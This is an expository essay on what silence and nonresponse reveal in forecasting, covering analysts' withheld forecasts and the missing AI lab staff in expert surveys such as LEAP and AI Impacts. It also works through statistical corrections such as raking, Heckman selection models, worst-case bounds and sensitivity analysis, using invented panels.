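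The spread of the published forecasts can also be a clue to the missing ones. Scherbina (2002), in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News*, found that average earnings forecasts for US companies were more over-optimistic when analysts disagreed more. She attributes this to analysts withholding low forecasts. Suppose analysts' forecasts follow a normal distribution centred on the correct figure of $1.00 a share, and anyone below $0.90 keeps quiet. If the standard deviation is 5 cents, only 2% of analysts keep quiet and the average hardly changes. If it is 20 cents, 31% keep quiet and the average of the rest is $1.10.

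A larger effect on share prices appears in China, where analysts almost never publish negative opinions. Shi and Yang (2024), in *The Truth of Silence*, examined 866,871 analyst reports from 2010 to 2023, of which only 0.13% recommended selling. They measured silence by the average time since each brokerage's last report on a company. The 10% of companies with the longest silences returned −0.28% a month, while the 10% with the shortest returned 0.71%, a gap of 0.99 percentage points.

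Chinese companies must disclose analysts' visits, so Shi and Yang could identify some silent analysts who were still following a company closely. The gap was 1.08 points where an analyst had visited during the silence and 0.95 points where none had. Dye's model predicts a larger gap after a visit, since a recent visitor is more likely to be informed. But the difference is small, and silence can also lower a share's price without revealing anything, because fewer favourable reports attract fewer buyers.

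Brokerage closures let researchers separate the effect of losing an analyst from the effect of the analyst's opinion. Kelly and Ljungqvist (2009), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, studied 14,939 cases between 2000 and 2005 in which coverage of a company ended because a brokerage closed or shrank its research department. These analysts hadn't chosen to drop the company, so their silence wasn't evidence of bad news. The share price still fell by about half a percent on the day, which they attribute to investors having less information. A fall in price after an analyst goes quiet therefore doesn't prove that the analyst was hiding bad news.

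### Reading silence in AI

The theory applies best to test results for models that companies have already released. A company wants people to believe its model is good, has almost certainly run the well-known tests, and can publish scores that outsiders can check. If it reported a benchmark for its last three models but leaves it out for the new one, the most likely explanation is a poor score. The inference is weaker for an unreleased model, because outsiders may not know whether the company has finished training it.

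No one can prove today that AI will reach a given level by 2035, whereas a student can show a transcript and an engineer could in principle show the log of a completed test. If people believe unsupported forecasts, someone who wants to raise others' estimates can announce 99% regardless of what they think, so they have no reason to stay silent. If nobody believes such forecasts, announcing one achieves nothing. In both cases, the theory gives no reason to infer a low forecast from silence.

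Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known can discourage exaggeration, especially on questions that close within months. But someone who cares only about their score has no reason to hide a high or low forecast, so their silence is not evidence of either. Company managers volunteer bad news more often than the disclosure models predict. Smith suggests they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. A forecaster who wants a similar reputation might publish an estimate their employer would dislike.

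If a confidentiality rule keeps every employee of an AI company silent at all times, their silence gives outsiders no reason to change their estimate. A silence that begins suddenly can be more informative. For example, an engineer might post monthly estimates of the probability that a model in development will pass a certain test, then stop after posting 50%. If the company's rule covers any result, good or bad, readers can infer that the engineer has probably seen one, but not whether it was good or bad. Readers should therefore stay at 50%, even though the engineer's own estimate is probably now close to 0% or 100%.

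The estimate should change if good and bad results are not equally likely to silence the engineer. Suppose the engineer stops posting 80% of the time after a pass and 20% of the time after a failure. The probability of a pass, given silence, is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If the two rates are 50% and 40%, it is only 56%. Outsiders can rarely estimate these rates well, and the engineer may have gone on holiday or changed jobs.

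A forecaster who leaves a question blank may just be short of time. Some experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel instead waived questions citing inside information, and someone who gives that reason is almost certainly informed. Readers can then infer that the published forecast may be badly out of date, but not whether it is too high or too low.

Silence can also become informative when a duty of confidentiality ends. Before a launch, outsiders learn little from employees not mentioning a test. If the company then allows them to discuss the model's results and they still say nothing about that test, the silence is more suspicious.

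A company that wants outsiders to learn nothing from its silence has to refuse to comment even when it has nothing to hide. It also has to stop announcing impressive results early, which can make it harder to attract investors and recruits. If it makes exceptions for good news, outsiders can learn something when it stays silent.

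## Detecting who is missing from AI surveys and panels

Regular readers may notice when one engineer stops posting estimates, but the organisers of a survey of thousands have to look for patterns in who replied. They usually know something about the people who didn't reply, such as their employer and years in the field, but not what those people would have forecast, so every test for missing forecasters is indirect.

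### Comparing participants with the invitation list

The simplest test is to compare participants with the sampling frame, the list of people the organisers could have invited. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run monthly by the Forecasting Research Institute, has a well-documented sampling frame. Murphy and colleagues found computer scientists through citation databases and conference papers, economists through similar sources, policy researchers through think tanks' staff pages, and industry staff through the author lists of leading AI models and a database of well-funded companies.

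| Group | Names on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part as people in industry. Superforecasters were far more willing than either group, and 60 of the 67 invited took part, although the panel pays them half as much per survey.

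The organisers started with 561 industry names and added more than 1,000 to get enough replies. This gave them a larger industry group, but Meng's formula implies that inviting more people doesn't remove a bias if the same kinds of people keep declining.

Within industry, the people most likely to have seen unreleased models work at the leading AI labs, which Murphy and colleagues define by the computing power used to train their models. Staff of these labs were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. These two shares are enough to compare response rates. Let s be the labs' share of invitees and r their share of respondents. If lab staff reply at rate a and everyone else at rate b, then

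r / (1 − r) = (a / b) × s / (1 − s)

so

a / b = (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.18 / 0.82) = 0.40

Lab staff replied at about 40% of the rate of other invitees. People tied to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, were 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they replied at about 2.4 times the rate of other invitees. Murphy and colleagues define such ties broadly and include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

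Both ratios are approximate because the invitee shares describe the original list, whereas some respondents joined through later invitations or other experts' recommendations. Industry's share of the list rose from 32% to 41% as the organisers added names. If the labs' share rose too, their staff were even more reluctant than the calculation suggests.

In other respects, the participants resembled the invitees. Half had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of invitees, and the top-cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, against 148,000 for those on the list. A survey can therefore attract many eminent experts and still have too few people from the labs.

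This test can't detect anyone who was never on the invitation list. Murphy and colleagues wanted 550 staff from well-funded AI companies but could identify only 370. Their database had no contact details for three of the ten best-funded companies, or for seven of the next twenty. To identify staff at the labs, they relied on published lists of each model's contributors. An engineer whose name appears in no public document is not invited, and so is not counted as a refusal.

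### What reweighting reveals

Once organisers know which groups are underrepresented, they can give members of those groups more weight and see whether the pooled forecast changes. Murphy and colleagues used raking, which adjusts the weights until the respondents' known traits match those of the invitees. They raked on experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a leading lab, and gave each of the four expert groups equal weight. In the first survey, this raised the weighted share of leading-lab employees from 8% to 16% and cut that of people tied to Effective Altruism from 28% to 12%.

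Reweighting barely changed the results. In each of the first three surveys, its median effect on a forecast was zero. It did matter for a few questions, where the largest shifts were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28. If experts' forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, those shifts would be 7.6 and 5.6 points.

The small effect suggests that uneven participation across the listed traits did little to distort the forecasts. Doubling the weight of lab staff changes the forecast only if the lab staff who replied disagree with the other respondents, and Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Similarly, the eagerness of Effective Altruism supporters to take part would have distorted the forecasts much more if their views had been very different from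 those of other experts.

### An eight-hour survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, had an even harder time recruiting. They contacted 4,866 experts and got 147 completed surveys (3%), with 90 from economists, 30 from AI industry staff and 27 from policy researchers. They kept the 121 from respondents who met their criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

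Industry staff were again the least likely to take part. The invitation lists had about 2,200 industry names, including some duplicates, and about 600 policy names, so the response rates were roughly 1.4% for industry staff and 4.5% for policy researchers, about a threefold difference. The gap was much the same in two surveys with different questions, workloads and pay, which suggests that it reflects something about working in the AI industry rather than a flaw in one survey.

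Karger and colleagues used an AI system and human assistants to look up public information about the economists who hadn't taken part. Only 26% of participants had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those on the list. Participants were also more often European (60% against 41%) and less often highly cited. The researchers had hoped for 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but their final sample had two.

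Reweighting the economists by experience and continent had the most effect on their forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030. It lowered their median forecast of economic growth around 2050 from 4.0% a year to 3.5%, and their forecast of the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 from 58% to 55%. Karger and colleagues call the effects minimal and point out that they are well within the forecasters' own uncertainty. But the share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6% in 2025, so reweighting increased the expected fall from 4.6 percentage points to 7.6.

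The underrepresented economists expected rapid AI progress to add less to growth but put more people out of work, so it would have been wrong to assume that they were simply more sceptical about AI.

Only the economist group was large enough to reweight. Karger and colleagues say that the results for the other groups describe the people they recruited rather than the wider profession. The industry group's results are therefore uncorrected, even though it had the lowest response rate. It has only 27 members, so each is almost 4% of the group.

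### The AI Impacts survey and its critics

Much of the public argument over response bias concerns a larger survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 it wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

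In Meng's formula, the response rate p affects the error through the factor √((1 − p) / p). The table compares this factor for the three surveys.

| Survey | Time it takes | Invited | Took part | Response rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (2023) | About 15 minutes | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2.4 |
| LEAP (2025) | About 44 minutes a month | 4,013 | 280 | 7% | 3.7 |
| Karger and colleagues | About 8 hours | 4,866 | 147 | 3% | 5.7 |

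Long surveys get more careful answers, but from fewer people. If participation were equally selective in all three surveys, and forecasters disagreed equally in each, the eight-hour survey would have more than twice the error of the 15-minute one.

AI Impacts took several steps to keep the survey from attracting only people with strong views. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the organisers offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

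The researchers also looked up the traits of people who hadn't replied. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they were only about a tenth of the invitees, which limits the bias from their low response rate. If women's forecasts for some milestone were on average ten years later than men's, the survey's average would be only about four months too early.

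People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Those who replied expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents did and thought it more dangerous, so a representative sample would probably have given earlier dates.

Critics have focused on the survey's risk estimates. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

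Some critics thought that unworried researchers had quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace replies that 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%, so the objection fails for 2023. But only 73% finished the 2022 survey. By the same reasoning, the median among everyone who started it could be anywhere between the 32nd and 68th percentiles of the finishers' answers.

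Others objected to the low response rate of 15%. Grace compares it with an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. The comparison shows that AI Impacts did well by the standards of the field, but not that the replies are representative, since the other surveys may be biased too. The worst-case calculation doesn't help here either, because the 85% who didn't reply are a majority and could in principle put the median anywhere.

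The main dispute is about how many respondents came from the AI safety community. Grace agrees that its members were probably more eager to take part, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them belonged to that community and replied at 2.4 times the others' rate, as people tied to Effective Altruism did in LEAP, they would have made up about 4.6% of invitees. Reducing their weight to 4.6% would move the median only to the current 47th percentile, even if all their risk estimates were above the median.

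Grace's other main argument is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median risk of 5%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the median can stay the same when views change. Between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Many people choose 5% because it is a round number, so two groups with different views can have the same median. Leaving out the most worried respondents also doesn't add the views of any researchers who ignored the survey because they thought the subject was silly.

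The critics are probably wrong that enthusiasts for AI safety produced the 5% median. The mean is more vulnerable to their influence, because a few very high estimates can raise it a lot.

The AI Impacts survey invited people who had recently published at academic venues, so it left out engineers whose companies keep their work secret. For forecasts of AI capabilities, this omission is a bigger weakness than the enthusiasm of safety researchers. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ.

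### Late replies and refusals

People who reply only after several reminders are probably more like those who never reply than people who answer at once are. Organisers can therefore compare early and late replies to estimate how the missing forecasts differ. Suppose 8% of invitees answer the first invitation and give an event a 40% chance on average, and another 7% answer after reminders and give it 46% on average. The respondents' average is 42.8%. If the people who never replied resemble the late group, the average for all invitees is 45.5%.

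AI Impacts' surveys would suit a comparison of early and late respondents, since reminders produce about half of the replies. In 2022, 8% to 9% of invitees replied to the first invitations, and several reminders brought the total to about 17%. In 2023, the organisers sent most invitees four reminders in nine days.

The comparison assumes that reluctance is a matter of degree, so that everyone would eventually answer with enough reminders. This is reasonable for a busy professor, but an engineer whose employer forbids forecasts won't answer no matter how many reminders we send. We therefore learn little about what the engineer has seen from a professor who answers after the fourth reminder.

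A more direct test is to choose some non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them, perhaps by telephone, with more money, or with a single question instead of a full survey. If nearly all of them answer, their answers represent those of the other non-respondents. For this reason, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50.

AI Impacts has so far tried something much more limited. In 2024 it gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could quickly say why. Out of tens of thousands, 12 did. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI progress. Even in a random sample, two out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%, and these 12 were volunteers. Their answers are also hard to interpret, because someone who says they have no time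 might have found some if they had been more worried about AI.

When lab staff decline to take part, the organisers could follow up by first asking why, without asking for a forecast. Many employees who can't discuss their company's models could still say that confidentiality was the reason. The organisers could then count the missing forecasts that they are unlikely to make up for by weighting the responses they did receive.

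### People who leave a panel

When members leave a panel, the organisers still have their earlier forecasts, which a single survey can't provide. If those who left had expected faster progress than those who stayed, even after adjusting for known traits, their absence is probably not ignorable.

In LEAP, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and by another 4% between the second and third. The later drop was 7.2% among policy researchers, 5.3% among industry staff and 1.7% among economists. The 23% drop is large enough to create a false trend if the experts who left forecast differently from those who stayed.

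Comparing the early forecasts of people who leave a panel with those of people who stay does not work if people leave because of something they have just learned. An engineer might join a panel in June with the same views as everyone else, see a surprising test result in July and stop answering in August. The engineer's June forecast would look ordinary, so the organisers would conclude that the panel had not lost any unusual views.

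AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, so it can't run this test by following the same people. Its forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The organisers expanded the survey from two publication venues to six between those years, but that can't explain most of the shift, because respondents who had published at the original two venues held very similar views to the full sample. Researchers may have changed their minds after ChatGPT was launched, or a different mix of them may have replied.

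### Revisions that run in one direction

Another test needs only the published forecasts. If readers could tell that a forecast of 40% was going to be 50% next month, it should already be 50%. Writing P₁ for the forecast now and P₂ for the forecast at some later date, a pool that makes full use of public evidence should satisfy

average(P₂ − P₁) = 0

whatever was publicly known at the earlier date. A pool that lacks insiders who have mostly seen good results will fail this test, because its forecasts will tend to rise each time a company publishes something.

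So far, revisions to AI timelines have not run consistently in one direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. These revisions aren't independent, because a single surprise, such as ChatGPT, can move the forecasts for every task. Together they provide little more evidence of a pattern than one revision would. Even if they were independent, the evidence would be mild, since a fair coin gives at least 21 heads in 32 tosses about one time in 18. Over the longer period since the 2016 survey, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Kokotajlo and other well-known forecasters moved their timelines later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

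Forecast dates can drift later even when forecasters make no mistake. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of happening every year, and forecasters correctly expect to wait about ten years for it. In 2016 they say 2026. If it still hasn't happened by 2022, they say 2032. Testing only the milestones AI hasn't reached will make forecasters seem always too early, so a fair test must also include those it has reached.

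A pool can pass this test and still lack decisive information. In the earlier example of the engineer who stops posting, readers stay at 50% until the company announces the result. If half of such results are good and half are bad, the readers' revisions will average zero, even though the engineer knew the result before the announcement. The test detects missing insiders only when their information leans one way. Failing the test doesn't prove that insiders are missing either, since forecasters who react slowly to public news also revise in predictable directions.

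LEAP will provide better data because Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat questions from the panel's second year onwards, which will let them track how individual experts revise their forecasts on the same question.

### The lab staff who did not answer

None of these tests can show whether the lab staff who took part resemble those who didn't. If LEAP's overall response rate was 7%, the labs' shares of invitees and respondents imply that about 3% of invited lab staff replied, compared with 8% of everyone else. Raking uses the answers of the lab staff who replied to represent the roughly 97% who didn't.

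Suppose the lab staff who replied and everyone outside the labs give an event a 50% chance. If the lab staff who didn't reply would also say 50%, the average for all invitees is 50%. If they would say 80%, it is about 55%. Raking gives 50% in both cases. Missing their answers could harm the forecast's accuracy by much more than five points, because they may have the evidence that settles the question.

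The small differences between LEAP's groups may therefore mean that people in industry know little about these questions that outsiders don't, or that those who know more stayed away and the ones who answered had seen only what everyone else had. There is some support for the second explanation, because some panel members skip questions on which they have inside information, so at least a few of the best-informed answers are missing even from people who joined.

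We can't tell from a panelist's employer whether they know about unreleased models. Twenty of the panel's industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. One may test unreleased models every day, while another may design chips and learn about new models from the news.

A lab employee who skips a question about benchmark scores may still answer one about electricity use or drug discovery. As a partial check, the organisers could compare employees who skipped the benchmark question with their colleagues on the questions both groups answered. If those who skipped it usually expect faster progress, the panel's forecast on that question is probably too slow. If they usually agree with their colleagues, the forecasts they withheld could still be very different, because inside information about one test need not change anyone's view of electricity use.

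## Correcting the pooled forecast

Organisers who know that some groups rarely answered can try to estimate what the pooled forecast would have been if everyone had answered. Any such estimate requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume. An invented panel makes the methods easy to compare, because we can decide in advance what the non-respondents think.

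### An invented panel

Suppose researchers ask 200 staff at leading AI labs and 800 other experts to estimate the probability that an AI model will pass some test by December.

| | Lab staff | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 200 | 800 |
| Answered | 10 | 90 |
| Mean forecast of those who answered | 40% | 20% |
| Mean forecast of those who stayed silent | 60% | 20% |

The organisers know everything in the table except the last row. The mean of the 100 answers is (10 × 40% + 90 × 20%) / 100 = 22%. If everyone had answered, it would have been (10 × 40% + 190 × 60% + 800 × 20%) / 1,000 = 27.8%.

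Most corrections aim to estimate the average opinion of all the experts, including those who withheld their forecasts. But if the silent lab staff would say 60% because they have seen promising early results that would persuade the other experts too, the most accurate forecast is about 60%, even if the average is lower.

### Weighting the answers

The simplest correction weights each group by its share of the invitation list. Lab staff are 20% of the invitees but only 10% of the respondents, so the weighted mean is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%. This closes about a third of the gap between 22% and 27.8%.

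Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure. Each respondent's weight is one divided by the probability that someone with their traits replies. Among lab staff, 5% replied, so each lab respondent counts as 20 people. Among the others, 11.25% replied, so each respondent counts as about 8.9. When there are many traits, organisers can estimate these probabilities with a statistical model, so they don't need respondents with every combination of traits.

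Raking, which Murphy and colleagues used for their panel, requires only the total for each trait. Suppose that half of the invitees have more than ten years' experience, but the organisers don't know how many of those work at labs. Among the respondents, 4 of the 10 lab staff and 26 of the 90 others are experienced. The organisers first weight by employer, as before. The experienced respondents then represent 311 of the 1,000 invitees instead of 500, so the organisers multiply their weights by 1.61 and everyone else's by 0.73. This makes lab staff represent 216 invitees instead of 200, so the organisers adjust for employer again. They alternate between the two adjustments until both totals are right.

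Unequal weights make the result noisier, because it depends more on a few people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Weighting by employer alone gives 1,000² / (10 × 20² + 90 × 8.9²) = 90, so the 100 answers are about as informative as 90 equally weighted ones. Raking on experience as well reduces the figure to 77. Unlike Meng's measure, this one covers only random noise, so weighting by employer alone would give 90 whether the silent lab staff would have said 40% or 60%.

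All these weights assume that absence is ignorable, meaning that within each group, the people who didn't reply would have given the same answers on average as those who did. The weights are designed to measure expert opinion, and they do little to improve accuracy, because a group's share of an invitation list has nothing to do with how much its members know.

Weighting can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the ten lab staff who replied were unusually optimistic about AI progress, and the 190 who did not reply would have said 10% on average. The true mean would then be 18.3%, and weighting would have raised the estimate from 22% to 24%, further from that mean.

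### Modelling the decision to reply

Selection models allow the decision to reply to depend on the forecast itself. The economist James Heckman described the best-known one in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979, reprinted in 2013). It has one equation for whether a person replies and another for their forecast:

the person replies if a + bZ + u > 0

F = μ + e

Here Z is something that affects whether people reply, such as the payment on offer, and u stands for everything else that does. F is the person's forecast, μ is the mean forecast of the whole group, which we want to know, and e is the person's difference from that mean. The model assumes that u and e follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. If ρ is negative, people with high forecasts are less willing to reply. With σ as the standard deviation of e, and u scaled to have a standard deviation of 1,

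respondents' mean = μ + ρσλ

where λ depends only on the response rate. It is 2.06 at a response rate of 5%, 1.40 at 20%, 0.80 at 50% and zero at 100%. Heckman's insight was that selection bias works like leaving a variable out of a regression, and λ is the missing variable.

The replies from the ten lab staff give one equation, 40 = μ + 2.06ρσ, where μ is the true mean for all lab staff. To get a second equation, the organisers could pick another 200 lab staff at random and offer them $500 each. Suppose 20% of them reply, with a mean of 46%, so that 46 = μ + 1.40ρσ. Solving for both unknowns gives ρσ = −9 and μ = 59%. The estimate for the whole panel is then 0.2 × 59% + 0.8 × 20% = 27.8%.

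The answer is right because the example follows the model exactly, but a small change in the data would make it wrong. A mean of 44% in the paid group would have given an estimate of 52% for lab staff, and a mean of 48% would have given 65%. With only 10 replies in one group and 40 in the other, and a standard deviation of 20 points among individual forecasts, the margin of error would be more than 30 points in either direction.

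The method also needs a Z that changes whether people reply without changing what they would say. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives random payments as an example. Seniority would be a poor choice, because senior people may be busier and hold different views about AI. Without a suitable Z, software can still produce an estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumption that u and e are normally distributed.

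Like weighting, a selection model estimates the average opinion of the people invited. Even with a good Z, the estimate can be badly wrong if people who can be paid to take part differ from those who would refuse any payment.

### Worst-case bounds

Organisers can avoid theories about silence altogether by working out how low and how high the mean could be. As Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Selection in Surveys*, the economist Charles Manski proposed this in 1989. If the response rate is p and the respondents' mean is m, the mean for everyone lies between

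p × m and p × m + (1 − p)

The lower limit is what the pooled forecast would be if every silent person said 0%, and the upper limit is what it would be if they all said 100%. In the invented panel, the limits are 0.1 × 22% = 2.2% and 2.2% + 90% = 92.2%. The distance between them always equals the share of people who stayed silent.

These bounds assume almost nothing, and they contain the true mean of 27.8%. They mislead only if someone treats them as more than limits. For example, their midpoint, 47.2%, is much further from the true mean than the raw mean of 22% is. The bounds also apply only to the average forecast, and a decisive test result could put the most accurate forecast outside them.

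Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If the silent lab staff would give at least 40% on average, and the other silent forecasters between 10% and 30%, the mean must lie between 16.9% and 42.5%. This narrower range is much more useful, but organisers have to defend each assumption.

### A test against the truth

Survey organisers can rarely check these corrections, because they don't know what the people who didn't reply would have said. Dutz and colleagues could check them with a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown, because official records showed who had a job, including among people who didn't reply. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they took part. The response rate was 46% among people with no chance of winning and 52% among those with a 7% or 10% chance.

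| Method | Estimated share employed before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Respondents with no chance of a card | 63% |
| Respondents with a 7% or 10% chance | 68% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds, using the random payments | 34% to 83% |
| Selection model with a straight-line relationship | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |
| *Official records* | *57%* |

Heckman's model did much worse than no correction. People who took part only because of the payment were more likely to have jobs than people who would have replied anyway. The model's estimate of employment was therefore even higher for those who still refused, although they were less likely to have jobs.

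Dutz and colleagues think some non-respondents saw the invitation and declined, perhaps because they were busy at work, while others never saw it. A larger payment attracts people in the first group, but only a reminder can reach those in the second. People who replied after a late reminder were indeed less likely to have jobs than those who replied earlier. Dutz and colleagues therefore built a model that uses both payments and the timing of reminders, and its estimates were closer to the truth than those from standard methods.

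Dutz and colleagues also weighted the answers by age, gender, immigration status and schooling, but most of the bias remained. In the group with the best chance of a card, the unweighted answers overstated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points, and weighting increased the error to 4.6 points. They also tried narrowing the worst-case bounds by assuming that nonrespondents differed from respondents in the direction that the payments suggested. The narrower bounds excluded the true value for all six outcomes they studied.

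One Norwegian survey about jobs isn't enough to estimate how large such errors would be in an AI survey. But AI labs also have at least two kinds of staff who don't give forecasts, those who are too busy and those whose employer forbids it. Suppose the engineers who accept $500 to answer are less excited about AI than those who answer unpaid, and give an average forecast of 36%. Heckman's model would then put the mean for all lab staff at 28% instead of 59%. The estimate for the whole panel would be 21.5%, which is less accurate than the raw mean.

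Organisers who don't trust the model can still use random payments to detect bias. If silence were unrelated to people's answers, groups offered different payments would give the same answers on average. In Norway, 10.4% of respondents with the best chance of a card had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 7.5% of those with no chance. A difference like this shows that at least one group's answers are biased. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because it would reveal nothing about people who wouldn't respond for any of the payments offered.

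### Sensitivity analysis

Instead of choosing one assumption about the silent people, organisers can try several and publish all the results. Let d be the difference, in percentage points, between the mean forecast of the silent lab staff and that of the lab staff who answered, and let g be the same difference for the other experts. The mean for everyone in the invented panel is then

24 + 0.19d + 0.71g

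because the silent lab staff are 19% of the invitees and the silent others are 71%.

| Silent lab staff | Silent others 10 points lower | Silent others the same | Silent others 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points lower | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% |
| The same | 16.9% | 24.0% | 31.1% |
| 20 points higher | 20.7% | 27.8% | 34.9% |
| 40 points higher | 24.5% | 31.6% | 38.7% |

A 10-point difference among the other experts changes the estimate by 7.1 points, nearly twice as much as a 20-point difference among lab staff. The ordinary academics who didn't reply are therefore at least as large a concern as the labs for anyone estimating what experts believe.

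The priorities can be reversed when the goal is accuracy. Suppose lab staff know everything the other experts know, and more. The best forecast is then probably close to the mean for all lab staff, which is 40 + 0.95d. A 20-point difference between silent and responding lab staff would change that mean by 19 points, but the average opinion by only 3.8.

Organisers can also work backwards from a decision. If a government would act on an average of 30% or more, the silent lab staff would have to average about 72% to reach that threshold, assuming that the other silent forecasters agree with those who answered. If the threshold were 50%, the silent lab staff could not change the decision, since even forecasts of 100% from all of them would raise the average to only 35.4%.

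The quality of a sensitivity analysis depends on the range of differences that organisers test between forecasters who replied and those who withheld their estimates. Organisers could base this range on the gap between early and late replies, or between paid and unpaid ones, then widen it to allow for forecasters who would never share an estimate. If they test only small differences, the results will look stable whatever the silent forecasters think.

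### Skipped questions

When people skip some questions, their other answers can help fill the gaps. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues) describes a method that uses logical links between questions. Suppose the mean forecast is 10% for "a model passes the test" and 20% for "a model passes the test and its developer releases it", because different people answered each question. These can't both be right, since the second event can't happen without the first. The method makes the submitted forecasts consistent while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. If two people answered each question, both figures become 15%.

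In an AI survey, this method could recover part of a withheld forecast. An engineer might skip the question about whether a model will pass the test but give a high probability that it will both pass and reach customers, which would raise the pooled forecast for passing. Because the method changes the forecasts people submitted, it is more suitable for improving accuracy than for measuring opinion.

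Predd and colleagues suggest that people may skip a question to express ignorance. If an engineer instead skips it because of what they know, the method relies on the people who did answer. When those people are wrong, it may move a well-informed forecast on a linked question towards their mistaken forecasts.

### Panels that meet repeatedly

When a panel answers the same question several times, organisers have past forecasts for many of the absent members. Engelberg, Manski and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters over time or, for people who insist on an average, comparing averages for a fixed group.

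Suppose the hypothetical panel votes again after five of its ten lab staff have left. In the first round, the five who left and the five who stayed both averaged 40%. The 95 people who answer both times raise their forecasts by 1 point on average, from 21.05% to 22.05%. But the published mean rises only from 22% to 22.05%, because the first-round figure included the five people who left.

The simplest fixed group is the 95 people who answered twice. To include the five who left, the organisers must assume something about how those five changed their minds. Engelberg and colleagues assume that each unseen change fell within the range of the observed ones. If the changes among the 95 averaged about +1 point and ranged from −10 to +20, the average change for all 100 lies between about +0.5 and +2 points.

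In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using a fixed group of forecasters made little difference to the trend in expected inflation but did affect the trend in uncertainty, which Engelberg and colleagues measured by how widely each forecaster spread their probabilities. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, uncertainty fell among people who answered both surveys but appeared to rise when the comparison included all respondents to each survey.

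Tracking a fixed group of forecasters shows how their opinions change but doesn't make the pooled forecast more accurate, and such groups shrink quickly. In 2004, the survey's staff considered publishing figures for forecasters who had answered every round since 1999, but no one had. Bounds on how much the missing forecasters changed their estimates can fail if they left because of what they learned. An engineer who stops answering after seeing a model pass the test may have raised her estimate from 40% to 99%, a change far outside the range among those who stayed.

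Capistrán and Timmermann aim for accuracy instead. Their preferred correction ignores who is missing and uses the panel's past errors:

corrected forecast = α + β × mean forecast

The organisers estimate α and β by comparing earlier mean forecasts with what happened. If α were 4 percentage points and β were 1.1, the invented panel's 22% forecast would become 28.2%.

Capistrán and Timmermann tested several methods on forecasts of 14 US economic variables. They got the best results by using this correction only when it had clearly improved past forecasts, and otherwise keeping the simple mean. This beat the simple mean for nearly half of the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment. Regressions that estimated a separate weight for each forecaster did worse than the simple mean for every variable. These regressions compare forecasters over the same period, and turnover leaves too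 few who overlap for long enough. Filling in people's missed rounds from their other forecasts didn't beat the simple mean either.

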